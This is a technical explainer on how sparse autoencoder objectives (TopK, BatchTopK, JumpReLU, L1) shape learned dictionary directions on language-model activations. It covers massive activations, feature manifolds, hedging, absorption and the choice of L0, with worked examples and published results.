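The table lists the terms of each objective. In all of them, only the reconstruction error directly trains the decoder's directions. The sparsity penalties depend only on the coefficients, the thresholds and, in some cases, the lengths of the decoder's columns, so their gradients don't change the directions. Sparsity affects the directions indirectly, by determining which latents are active, and how strongly, when the error is computed. The angles between directions are therefore unconstrained in these objectives unless the experimenter adds a separate geometric penalty.

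| Objective | Fixes | Penalises | Leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Column lengths, by a separate constraint | Error; sum of the coefficients | L0, both per input and on average |
| Gated | Nothing about the count | Error; an L1 term, plus an auxiliary loss | L0; coefficient sizes, separately from selection |
| JumpReLU with L0 | Nothing, or a target L0 that training may miss | Error; number of active latents, or distance from the target | Count on each input; a threshold for each latent; coefficient sizes |
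| JumpReLU, as revised by Conerly and colleagues | Nothing about the count | Error; a levelling-off function of coefficient times column length; slightly, inactivity | Count on each input; a threshold for each latent; sizes of large coefficients |
| TopK | $k$ active latents on every input | Error; with AuxK, the error that dead latents fail to explain | Which latents are active and how often; coefficient sizes |
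| BatchTopK | An average of $k$ in each training batch; afterwards, one threshold for all latents | As for TopK | Count on each input; L0 on new data; coefficient sizes |

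## What the reconstruction error rewards and what it cannot see

Since only the reconstruction error trains the directions, any regularity in their arrangement has to come from that term. Expanding the square shows where the angles come in. With the bias left out as before,

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\sum_i z_i\,(u_i\cdot x) + \sum_i z_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\,(u_i\cdot u_j).$$

The angle between two directions appears only in the last sum, multiplied by both coefficients. Averaged over the data set, the inner product $u_i\cdot u_j$ therefore has weight $2\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$. If latents $i$ and $j$ are never active on the same input, that weight is zero, and whether their directions are at right angles or nearly identical has no direct effect on the error.

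The last sum corrects for double counting when directions that are active together overlap. A positive inner product makes this sum larger, but that alone doesn't push the directions apart, because the terms that contain $x$ change along with the inner product. For example, if two directions have an inner product of 0.8 and the activation is $u_1 + u_2$, with both coefficients equal to 1, the four terms are 3.6, −7.2, 2 and 1.6. They add up to zero, as they would at any other angle. Overlap raises the error only if it leads to wrong coefficients or a wrong support, as cross-talk in the encoder can.

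Averaging the gradient for a single direction, $-2z_i(x-\hat{x})$, over the data shows what that direction is fitted to. The part of the activation that the other active latents leave unreconstructed is $r_i = x - \sum_{j\neq i} z_j u_j$. With the column length fixed at one, the best $u_i$ points along $\mathbb{E}[z_i r_i]$, the average of these remainders weighted by latent $i$'s coefficient. A latent that is never active alongside latent $i$ can affect $u_i$ only by being selected for inputs that latent $i$ would otherwise get. With $k=1$, training resembles clustering, because the encoder assigns each input to the latent with the largest pre-activation and each direction moves towards the average of its group. Two groups that are close together in the data therefore produce two directions that are close together.

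### Three directions, arranged in two ways

The earlier dictionary has three unit directions in the plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the encoder weights are the same vectors. Each input is now one of these directions at amplitude 1, and the encoder is TopK with $k=1$. For the input at 0 degrees, the pre-activations are $1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. The encoder keeps only the first, so the coefficient is 1 and the error is zero. The error is also zero for the other two inputs, by symmetry.

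If the directions in both the data and the dictionary are moved to 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the input at 45 degrees gives pre-activations of 0.71, 1 and 0.71, and the input at 0 degrees gives 1, 0.71 and 0. The encoder again keeps the right latent with a coefficient of 1, so the error is zero. The first three directions share the plane equally, with a leverage of 2/3 each, while the second three have leverages of 3/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Both sets are still global minima of the reconstruction error for their own data.

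Exchanging the dictionaries shows that the error depends on geometry. On the inputs at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the evenly spread dictionary has squared errors of 0, 0.5 and 0.25, an average of 0.25. The uneven dictionary does worse on the evenly spread inputs, with errors of 0, 0.25 and 1. The last error is 1 because the input at 240 degrees has a negative pre-activation for every latent. The error therefore favors a dictionary arranged like the data. If a network has spread its features evenly, as in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, an accurate SAE will copy that arrangement, but a spread-out dictionary has a higher error when the features crowd together.

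Even this copying depends on $k$. With $k=2$, latents at 0 and 90 degrees reconstruct the 45-degree input exactly, each with a coefficient of 0.71. The third latent can then point at 270 degrees and stay dead without raising the error. TopK gives no advantage to a latent at 45 degrees, since it doesn't reward using fewer than $k$ latents. An L0 penalty favors that latent because it reduces the number of active latents on those inputs from two to one.

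### Frequent and strong content gets most of the fitting

The loss is an average of squares, so a feature's share of it grows with how often the feature occurs and with the square of its strength. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this explicit for very sparse features. They approximate the loss by a sum with one term per feature,

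$$\sum_f M_f\,\big\|v_f - W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}v_f)\big\|^2,$$

where $v_f$ is the feature's direction and $\sigma$ is the encoder's rule, such as ReLU or TopK. The weight $M_f$ is the probability that the feature occurs alone, multiplied by its mean squared strength when present. For example, a feature that occurs alone in 1 percent of inputs with a strength of 10 has a weight of 1. At a strength of 1 its weight would be 0.01, so the SAE gains a hundred times as much from fitting the stronger version.

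The approximation requires that an input contain at most about one feature on average. At that limit, the bound on its error is no smaller than the largest possible error, so the result is informative only when features are rarer still. SAEs on language models typically have dozens of latents active at once, so the formula indicates what training favours, but its weights shouldn't be taken literally.

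Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, reach a similar conclusion by modeling SAE training as the allocation of latents among features. If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, the best allocation of $N$ latents is one for each of the $N$ most frequent features. They note that this agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

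The squared strength matters most when one direction dominates. Language models write extremely large values, called massive activations, into a few entries of the activation at a few token positions, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along the first principal component (PC1), the single direction along which activations vary most. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the total splits into

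$$w_1 \times (\text{fraction missed along PC1}) + (1-w_1)\times(\text{fraction missed elsewhere}).$$

On Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, PC1 accounted for 99.89 percent of the total variance ($w_1$). The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly but missed 33 percent of the remaining variance. Because that remainder was only 0.11 percent of the total, the explained variance was still 99.96 percent.

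Not every published SAE has this problem. Delisle and Tan compared released dictionaries and found that the two error measures nearly agreed for several, including those that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2. Those SAEs rescale each activation before encoding it, which removes most of the dominance of large activations.

### When the most important latents depend on the seed

Different sets of latents can fit the same direction accurately. To test this, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs several times on the same activations with different random seeds. Most were TopK SAEs with 64 active latents and a dictionary of four times as many latents as the activations had dimensions. They measured a latent's importance by how much worse the language model predicted text when they set its coefficient to zero. They counted a latent as shared if another run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it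 was at least 0.7.

In five of the ten models, only 5 to 11 percent of the 50 most important latents were shared between runs, compared with 47 to 63 percent of the whole dictionary. One would expect the reverse, since the data should determine the important latents best. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 that were shared, for five models and five objectives.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
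|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |

This happens because a single strong direction has many sparse reconstructions. Suppose the activation is $a v$, where $v$ is the PC1 direction and $a$ is large. One latent along $v$ reconstructs it with a coefficient of $a$. Two latents tilted 60 degrees away from $v$ on opposite sides, each with a coefficient of $a$, also reconstruct it, because their components perpendicular to $v$ cancel. Both solutions have zero error, and the pair can tilt in any direction perpendicular to $v$, so different seeds end up with different pairs. The tilted latents also look important when a researcher removes them one at a time.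 Removing one leaves the other's perpendicular component uncancelled, and the squared error is $a^2$, the same as removing both.

Delisle and Tan found such latents in every model. They made up about 1 percent of the live latents, but on tokens with massive activations they filled about 63 of the 64 places in three models examined. In GPT-2, excluding the first token of each text from the ranking raised the shared fraction of the top 50 from 5.5 to 70 percent without retraining.

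An L1 penalty favors the aligned latent, whose coefficient is $a$, over the tilted pair, whose coefficients add up to $2a$. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the shared fraction of the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while L0 and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1 percent. This supports the idea that the reconstruction error did not determine which solution was learned. But the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and they became far more reproducible, whereas the simple calculation suggests that a single aligned latent would replace the tilted ones. The penalty evidently affects more about the solution than its alignment with PC1.

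An L0 penalty should also favour the aligned latent, because then one latent is active instead of two. The JumpReLU results don't test this, because those SAEs periodically recalibrated their thresholds from the data instead of learning them from an L0 penalty. BatchTopK doesn't favour the aligned latent across the whole batch either, because the total number of active latents is fixed, though an activation saved on one input can be used on another.

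The effect also depends on the model and layer. Neither Gemma model showed it under any objective. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11 percent of the variance, 96 percent of the top 50 latents were shared between runs without any correction. In affected models, Delisle and Tan removed most of the problem by subtracting PC1 before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. The shared fraction of the top 50 then reached 73 percent or more, but the figure for the whole dictionary stayed between 44 and 68 percent. Massive activations therefore explain why a small, prominent group of latents is unstable, but not why many others differ between runs.

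### Curved features and nearly parallel latents

Some features may not be single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plotted activations of Llama-3.1-8B for texts that varied in one respect, such as the day of the week, a temperature or a colour. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. Moving an activation along such a curve, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly. Researchers call these curves and surfaces feature manifolds.

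With $k=1$, the error can reward nearly parallel directions, such as the 360 directions spaced one degree apart. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the average squared error is 0.18 with four evenly spaced latents, 0.05 with eight, and 0.006 with 24. With 24 latents, neighbouring directions are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97, but adding more would still reduce the error. With $k=2$, four latents along the positive and negative axes reconstruct every point exactly, so adding more cannot reduce the error.

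Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added dozens of latents. The L1 penalty can favour this tiling even where it doesn't reduce the reconstruction error. A point midway between two axes needs coefficients that sum to 1.41 if the latents lie along the axes, but one coefficient of 1 if a latent points straight at it.

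Latents that go to a common manifold aren't available for rarer features. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. The number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$ if $\alpha < \beta$, but only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ if $\beta < \alpha$. In the second case, a growing share of the latents goes to features that already have some. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

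Nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real network, and Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. Their strongest evidence against it is that when the points lay anywhere between radius 0.5 and 2 instead of on a thin shell, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A likely reason is that a fixed threshold on a weighted sum can't pick out the same narrow range of angles at every radius. A threshold that admits only nearby angles at radius 1 admits a much wider range at radius 2 and nothing at radius 0.5. TopK ranks latents instead, and scaling the activation doesn't change the ranking, so TopK latents could still each cover a narrow range of angles. The toy experiments covered only ReLU and JumpReLU, so the reassuring result may not apply to TopK.

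Trained dictionaries show little sign of massive tiling. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, directions were closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but few were nearly parallel. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined one of these SAEs and found that the neighbours of these latents were dead. SAEs with an L1 penalty on Inception-v1, a vision model, had many more near-duplicates. These could be tilings, or they could be plain copies, since splitting one coefficient between two identical latents leaves the L1 penalty unchanged.

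Bhalla and colleagues describe a less extreme outcome, in which an SAE combines two ways of representing a manifold. It can capture the manifold with a small group of latents that spans the surrounding subspace and is active on every point, or it can tile the manifold with latents that each respond to one region. They proved that accurate reconstruction leads to capture by a small group, but only for an idealised encoder and a dictionary with coherence below $1/(2m-1)$, where $m$ is the dimension of the subspace. For a circle in a plane, every pair of dictionary directions must overlap by less than 1/3, which nothing in the training objective ensures. In practice they found a mixture, with many redundant latents responding to overlapping regions of different sizes. A person inspecting one of these latents would see only a fragment of the concept, even when the SAE reconstructs the manifold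 well.

Tiling may also explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different directions. Rotating an evenly spaced tiling of the circle by half a step gives a different set of directions with exactly the same error. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that some of the reported instability of SAEs comes from such different but equally valid decompositions.

### Which shapes an encoder can isolate

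The difference between a threshold and a ranking also matters for features that aren't curved. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the region of activation space where a latent can be active under each encoder. With ReLU and JumpReLU, that region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A latent can therefore respond to one concept alone only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. Three clusters at 0, 1 and 3 along a line break this condition, because no half-space contains the middle one and excludes both others. With TopK, the region is made up of wedges around the origin, so concepts have to differ in angle. TopK is also best suited to concepts that all have the same number of dimensions, because it uses the same number of latents on every input.

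They tested the first prediction on clusters in two dimensions, some close to the origin and some further out. They measured each latent by its F1 score, which is 1 if the latent is active on every member of a cluster and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate, and no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK latents scored about the same on both clusters, and not very well on either.

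Hindupur and colleagues tested the second prediction on five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded that cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents on the larger clusters. They didn't test BatchTopK, but it should help with this problem because the number of latents it uses can vary between inputs.

*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), an article for a general audience, makes the stronger claim that a latent will never activate for a concept outside its encoder's bounds. In the cluster experiment, however, the ReLU and JumpReLU latents did activate on the difficult cluster, but also on its neighbours. The reconstruction error can be low in such a case, because several unspecific latents can still add up to the right activation.

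The researchers also designed an encoder that compares an activation with learned prototypes by distance instead of by weighted sums. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster and had the most specific latents on activations from the vision model DINOv2. But each input in these experiments belonged to only one concept. The case for SAEs assumes that activations are sums of many features, and a cluster experiment can't show how much the shape of the encoder's regions matters for such sums.

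### Minima that training can get stuck in

Gradient descent may settle on a dictionary with nonzero error even when another dictionary would bring the error to zero. Tang and colleagues give a small example with two features at right angles that never occur together, two latents and $k=1$. Latent 1 points along the diagonal and is active for both features, while latent 2 is dead. The autoencoder reconstructs each feature as $(0.5, 0.5)$, with a squared error of 0.5. The remaining errors are $(0.5, -0.5)$ for the first feature and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ for the second. They cancel in the gradient for latent 1's direction, and because both are at right angles to the diagonal, the gradient for its encoder is also zero. Latent 2 receives no gradient because it is dead. Training therefore stops with a total error of 1 over the two features, although two latents along the axes would bring it to zero.

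If latent 1 in the same example pointed exactly at the first feature, it would reconstruct that feature perfectly and miss the second entirely, and the total error would again be 1. With only one live latent and equally weighted features, the error is therefore the same whether the latent represents one feature and misses the other or mixes the two.

Tang and colleagues prove that such states are widespread. Their approximate loss has a "partial minimum" with a positive error for every division of the features into groups, with one latent per group, that an encoder can produce and that puts several features in at least one group. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss, although changing both might. Training could therefore stall in many places, but the theorem doesn't show how often it does. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) has a related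 result that, in a simplified setting, the SAE loss has $2^d$ distinct local minima for some inputs.

To look for the effect in practice, Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. In one run they periodically reset dead latents to point towards poorly reconstructed activations, and the loss ended lower. The resets could have freed the SAE from a bad minimum, but having more live latents could also explain the lower loss, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

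Zero error doesn't guarantee the right features either. When there are more latents than features, many different encoders and decoders can bring the approximate loss to zero. Tang and colleagues show a case with four known features in which the loss is almost zero but none of the learned directions matches any of the features. On their larger artificial data set, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, TopK and BatchTopK recovered about 85 percent of the features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. So training can find most of the right directions even though a low error doesn't guarantee it, at least when the data are sparse sums of single directions. ReLU and JumpReLU recovered none of the features on the same data. For JumpReLU, this may be due more to poor tuning than to the objective, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it performed almost the same as BatchTopK on their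 own artificial data.

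## What happens when the number of active latents is set wrong

*Sparse but Wrong* argues that an SAE's L0 has a right value, and that latents stop matching features when L0 is higher or lower. Researchers have mostly treated the choice of L0 as a matter of preference, as long as the number is reasonably small. If the paper is right, pushing for fewer active latents can make each latent harder to interpret.

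### Two toy experiments

The smaller experiment has five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each is present in 40 percent of inputs, so two are active on average. The researchers call this average the true L0. Feature 0 tends to occur together with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly.

The researchers then set L0 to 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes only the average L0, and started training from the correct solution. The SAE moved away from that solution during training, so the result can't be a failure to find it. The latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a component of feature 0, but no components of one another.

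Reversing the correlations, so that feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, gave the same four latents a negative component of feature 0 instead of a positive one. This may be the more worrying case for language models, because most pairs of topics rarely appear together. The researchers give the example of a French poetry latent that contains a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

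The larger experiment had 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, with randomly chosen correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also 11, it again learned every feature. At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst.

Neither toy example contains superposition, because the features are at right angles and there are fewer of them than dimensions. The mixing therefore doesn't depend on interference between features. But this data is unusually easy, so the perfect recovery at the right L0 may not carry over to features that overlap.

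### Why the error rewards mixing

To measure how much the wrong latents reduced the error, the researchers built an SAE by hand from the 50 true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with its mixed latents. A typical input contains eleven features, so the correct dictionary has to leave out about six of them, and each omission adds about 0.8 to the error. A mixed latent recovers part of what is left out because it also includes the directions of features that often occur with its own.

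The paper's proof includes a simple case. Suppose 40 percent of inputs are French texts that mention a dog, 40 percent are French texts that don't, and the rest contain neither feature. The two feature directions are at right angles, each feature has strength 1 when present, and the SAE has one latent. If the latent points along French, it reconstructs the French texts without dogs perfectly but misses the dog in the texts that mention one, for an average error of 0.4 over all inputs. If it instead points along 0.6 parts French and 0.4 parts dog, rescaled to length one, the error is 0.31 on French texts without dogs and 0.08 on those with them, so the average error falls to 0.15.

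If the latent turns towards the dog direction by a small angle $\varphi$ (in radians), the error on texts without dogs rises by about $\varphi^2$, but the error on texts with dogs falls by about $2\varphi$. For small enough angles, the tilt lowers the overall error unless the two features never occur together. The latest version of the paper proves this for any number of features at right angles, in a TopK SAE that has no biases and reuses its decoder directions in the encoder. In that setting, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs contain more than $k$ features.

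This proof can't explain the negative components, though the paper also uses it to explain them. Without biases, the pull is always towards adding the missing feature, even when the two features are uncorrelated. In the five-feature experiment, however, uncorrelated features didn't mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign.

The decoder bias probably explains the difference. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features. The latent learned the first feature correctly, and the bias included the second at a strength of 0.2, the fraction of inputs that contained it. Once the bias supplies a feature's average amount, the latents only have to reconstruct deviations from that average. If dogs are rarer in French texts than elsewhere, the dog feature's average deviation is negative when the French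 latent is active, so that latent's direction gains a negative dog component. If the two features are independent, the deviations average to zero and the latent's direction gains no dog component.

Mixed latents also complicate steering, in which a researcher raises a latent's coefficient to change the language model's behavior. Raising the coefficient of a mixed latent changes several features at once, perhaps in a combination that never occurs in ordinary text. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that this helps explain why steering with SAEs has often given disappointing results, but doesn't test this explanation.

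### What a plot of sparsity against reconstruction can hide

Most papers that introduce a new kind of SAE plot explained variance against L0 and treat the method with the highest curve as the best. In the 50-feature toy model, this comparison favors the wrong dictionary below an L0 of 11, where the trained SAEs explained more variance than the SAE built from the true features. At an L0 of 1 or 2 they explained more than twice as much, although their directions barely resembled any true feature. These plots would therefore count against a training method that always found the correct features.

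The plots measure reconstruction correctly, so someone who only wants a compact approximation of the activations can rely on them. But when L0 is too low, they are misleading evidence about features. How often that happens depends on the right L0 for real models, which *Sparse but Wrong* estimates at about 200 to 250 for one layer of Gemma-2-2b. Most public SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, have an L0 below 100.

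Correcting a low L0 later in training may not undo the damage. In one experiment on the 50-feature toy, L0 moved steadily to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 training steps and stayed there for another 5,000. An SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones. This is probably because having too many active latents lets many dictionaries reconstruct equally well without pushing the SAE away from the correct one, while having too few pushes it towards mixtures of features. This is another reason to start with many active latents and reduce the number, as Makhzani and Frey did to keep their hidden units alive.

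### Detecting a wrong L0 from the directions

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the researchers looked for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. Their first measure was the decoder projection score. To compute it for a batch of $b$ activations, they subtracted the decoder bias from each activation and took the inner product of the result with every decoder direction. They then sorted all the products from largest to smallest and used the one at position $n \cdot b$ as the score. The number $n$ must be well above any plausible L0, so that this product belongs to a latent that should be inactive.

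If a latent's direction matches a single feature, its inner product with an activation that lacks the feature should be close to zero. A direction that mixes several features overlaps with any activation that contains one of them, which raises the score. In the 50-feature toy model, the score was lowest at an L0 of 11 for both $n=12$ and $n=18$, though it was nearly flat just above 11.

The latest version of the paper uses a simpler measure, the mean absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of directions. Suppose two latents stand for different features at right angles, but each direction also has a component of 0.3 along a third feature. Their cosine similarity is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ instead of zero. In the toy model, this measure was also lowest at the true L0. When L0 is too low, then, directions that overlap more than the features do can give a lower reconstruction error. Low overlap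 is less reliable evidence that the directions match the features, because random directions in a high-dimensional space also have a low average overlap.

For language models, the researchers compared this measure with sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled concept from only a few latents. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0 and scored them on more than 100 probing tasks. On layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, the mean cosine similarity had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, it was almost flat over a long range of higher L0 values, with its minimum somewhere in that range. In both models, the similarity rose steeply as L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near that point.

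On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the minimum was at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. JumpReLU also kept much more of its probing performance at high L0 than BatchTopK did. It was similarly robust in the toy model, where a wide range of penalty coefficients led to an L0 close to 11. The JumpReLU SAEs followed the revised recipe of Conerly and colleagues, so the result may not extend to the original JumpReLU objective.

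Probing scores did not vary much with L0. With 16 latents per classifier, F1 scores on layer 12 ranged from roughly 0.78 to 0.84 across L0 values from 10 to well above 2,000. The researchers recommend using the cosine measure to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low, but advise against using it to pinpoint the best one. They think it is most useful where no labelled concepts exist, as with SAEs trained on models of biology or chemistry. A procedure that adjusts L0 automatically during training worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

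### Feature hedging: too few latents

Having too few latents in the dictionary has much the same effect as having too few active ones. A latent that can't represent two correlated features separately learns a mix of both, because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a lower loss than reconstructing one perfectly and omitting the other. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this effect feature hedging, and they regard the mixing at low L0 as another form of it.

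Their simplest case has one latent and two features, and the second feature occurs only with the first, just as a text that mentions a poodle always mentions a dog. When a fifth of the dog texts were also poodle texts, the latent's poodle component was about a quarter as large as its dog component. The earlier tilt calculation gives a ratio of 0.24 for these frequencies.

An L1 penalty didn't stop a latent from mixing two features when the second occurred only with the first, because a latent for dogs, for example, isn't active more often if it also responds to poodles. The penalty did help when the second feature could also occur alone, since a mixed latent is then active on more inputs. In that case, a coefficient of 0.1 removed the mixing, but 0.001 was too weak. No penalty removed the mixing for negatively correlated features. When the SAE had a latent for each feature, it learned both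 correlated and anticorrelated pairs correctly.

Real dictionaries are probably too small as well, since even very wide SAEs seem to miss features. To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same text. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift that 64 random directions would give.

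The hedging degree was much higher in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, and it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

The decline with width agrees with the toy model, but the distance from zero is harder to interpret. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and both the new latents and the shifts in old ones probably point mostly along the high-variance directions. They would then overlap more than random directions do, even without hedging.

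In the same measurements, L0 had only a minor effect on hedging degree compared with width, which seems to conflict with *Sparse but Wrong*. But the test detects only mixing that decreases when latents are added. If an SAE mixes features because too few latents can be active at once, a larger dictionary with the same L0 still has that limit, so the test could miss much of this mixing.

### Feature absorption: a reward for incomplete latents

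Feature absorption can occur even when every feature has its own latent. It requires a hierarchy of features, such as "city in the USA" and "New York". An SAE may have a latent that appears to respond to American cities in general but stays inactive on New York and Detroit, because each of those cities has its own latent that also represents the general feature.

Suppose the city feature and the New York feature each have strength 1 and lie at right angles. With one latent along each feature, a text about New York activates both latents with a coefficient of 1. Suppose instead that the New York latent points midway between the two features, and the city latent's encoder subtracts the strength of the New York feature from that of the city feature. A text about New York then activates only the New York latent, with a coefficient of 1.41, and the reconstruction is still perfect. Other cities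 activate the city latent as before. For the New York text, L0 falls from 2 to 1, and the L1 penalty falls from 2 times its weight to 1.41 times its weight.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) defines a family of SAEs for two such features, ranging from no absorption to full absorption. It proves that every SAE in the family reconstructs the inputs perfectly, and that the sparsity loss falls as absorption increases. The reconstruction error therefore can't prevent absorption, and the sparsity loss rewards it.

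The type of sparsity term affects how training could reach absorption. Halfway to full absorption in the example, New York has coefficients of 0.5 and 1.12. Their sum has already fallen from 2 to 1.62, so an L1 penalty rewards every step. An exact count of active latents stays at 2 until the city latent switches off completely. TopK doesn't directly reward using fewer latents, but if an input contains more than $k$ features, absorption can free a place for another latent that reduces the error. A low $k$ should therefore encourage absorption as well as mixing.

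Chanin and colleagues showed the effect in an SAE trained on one general feature and three specific features that occurred only alongside it. The general latent's encoder weights acquired negative components along all three. Absorption leaves the general latent's own direction correct, whereas hedging changes its encoder and decoder in the same way.

Absorption is hard for a person to notice because the city latent's strongest examples all show American cities and suggest a label that is almost right. Narrower dictionaries reduce absorption because they have fewer specific latents that can absorb general features, but they increase hedging. Matryoshka SAEs have a similar tradeoff because their smallest nested portions are in effect narrow dictionaries.

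### Tests with overlapping features

SynthSAEBench combines these problems in one artificial data set, which has superposition, correlations and hierarchies. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to trees in which a feature occurs only if its more general parent does. On average, 34 features are active, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45.

Each latent was treated as a detector for the feature closest to its direction. The best average F1 score was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE. Linear probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Most of the information was therefore linearly readable from the activations, but the SAEs failed to isolate it. Curved features can't explain this failure because the data contain none.

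Two variations show that reconstruction can improve while the latents get worse. When features were more strongly correlated, SAEs explained more of the variance but their F1 scores fell slightly, as one would expect if latents mix features that occur together. When the features were packed into fewer dimensions, most SAEs reconstructed less accurately, but the kind that chooses its latents one at a time reconstructed more accurately while its latents matched the features less well. It had apparently learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features.

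These SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so some hedging was unavoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they expect SAEs trained on language models to be too narrow as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead matches the SAEs to the data. The data has 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and the SAEs have 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in one of the two variants of the data.

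Setting L0 correctly is therefore not enough, at least when features overlap this much. By a rough calculation, if the encoder reuses the true directions and all features are equally strong, cross-talk from 20 active features in 100 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.45 times the strength of one feature. On a typical input, about 40 absent features would then give a higher reading than the true strength of an active one. With 34 active features in 768 dimensions, as in SynthSAEBench, the standard deviation is 0.21 times the strength of one feature, and absent features would almost never give such a high reading. We don't know which case is closer to a real language model. TopK's success in one variant shows that training can sometimes find the directions even with so much cross-talk.

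### Whether there is one right L0

The "true L0" of the toys is an average, so some inputs contain more features and others fewer. If the features in the five-feature toy were independent, 32 percent of inputs would contain more than two. BatchTopK can give those inputs more latents, but TopK with $k=2$ can't, and by the proof above this pulls training away from the correct dictionary. Strictly speaking, any $k$ below the largest number of features in any input is therefore too low, but with $k$ set to that number, inputs with fewer features get latents they don't need. In practice the pull can be weak. In one test with $k$ set to the average, TopK recovered nearly all the features.

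The right L0 may also differ between latents. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, *Sparse but Wrong* compares the inner products between activations and directions at several values of L0. At an L0 of 200, most were close to zero. At 750, the peak around zero was narrower, but a second group of large values appeared. The researchers suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. That would explain why JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, tolerates a high L0 better than BatchTopK.

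The size of the dictionary also matters, as acknowledged in an appendix to the paper. A small dictionary tracks only some of an input's features, so it should need fewer active latents than there are active features. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 of 25 worked well for most SAEs with 4,096 latents, although 34 features were active on average. The right L0 therefore depends on both the data and the dictionary, and can't be determined from the language model alone.

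For curved features, the right number of active latents is ambiguous, since an SAE can represent the same point on a circle with one latent or two. *Sparse but Wrong* covers only features that are single directions.

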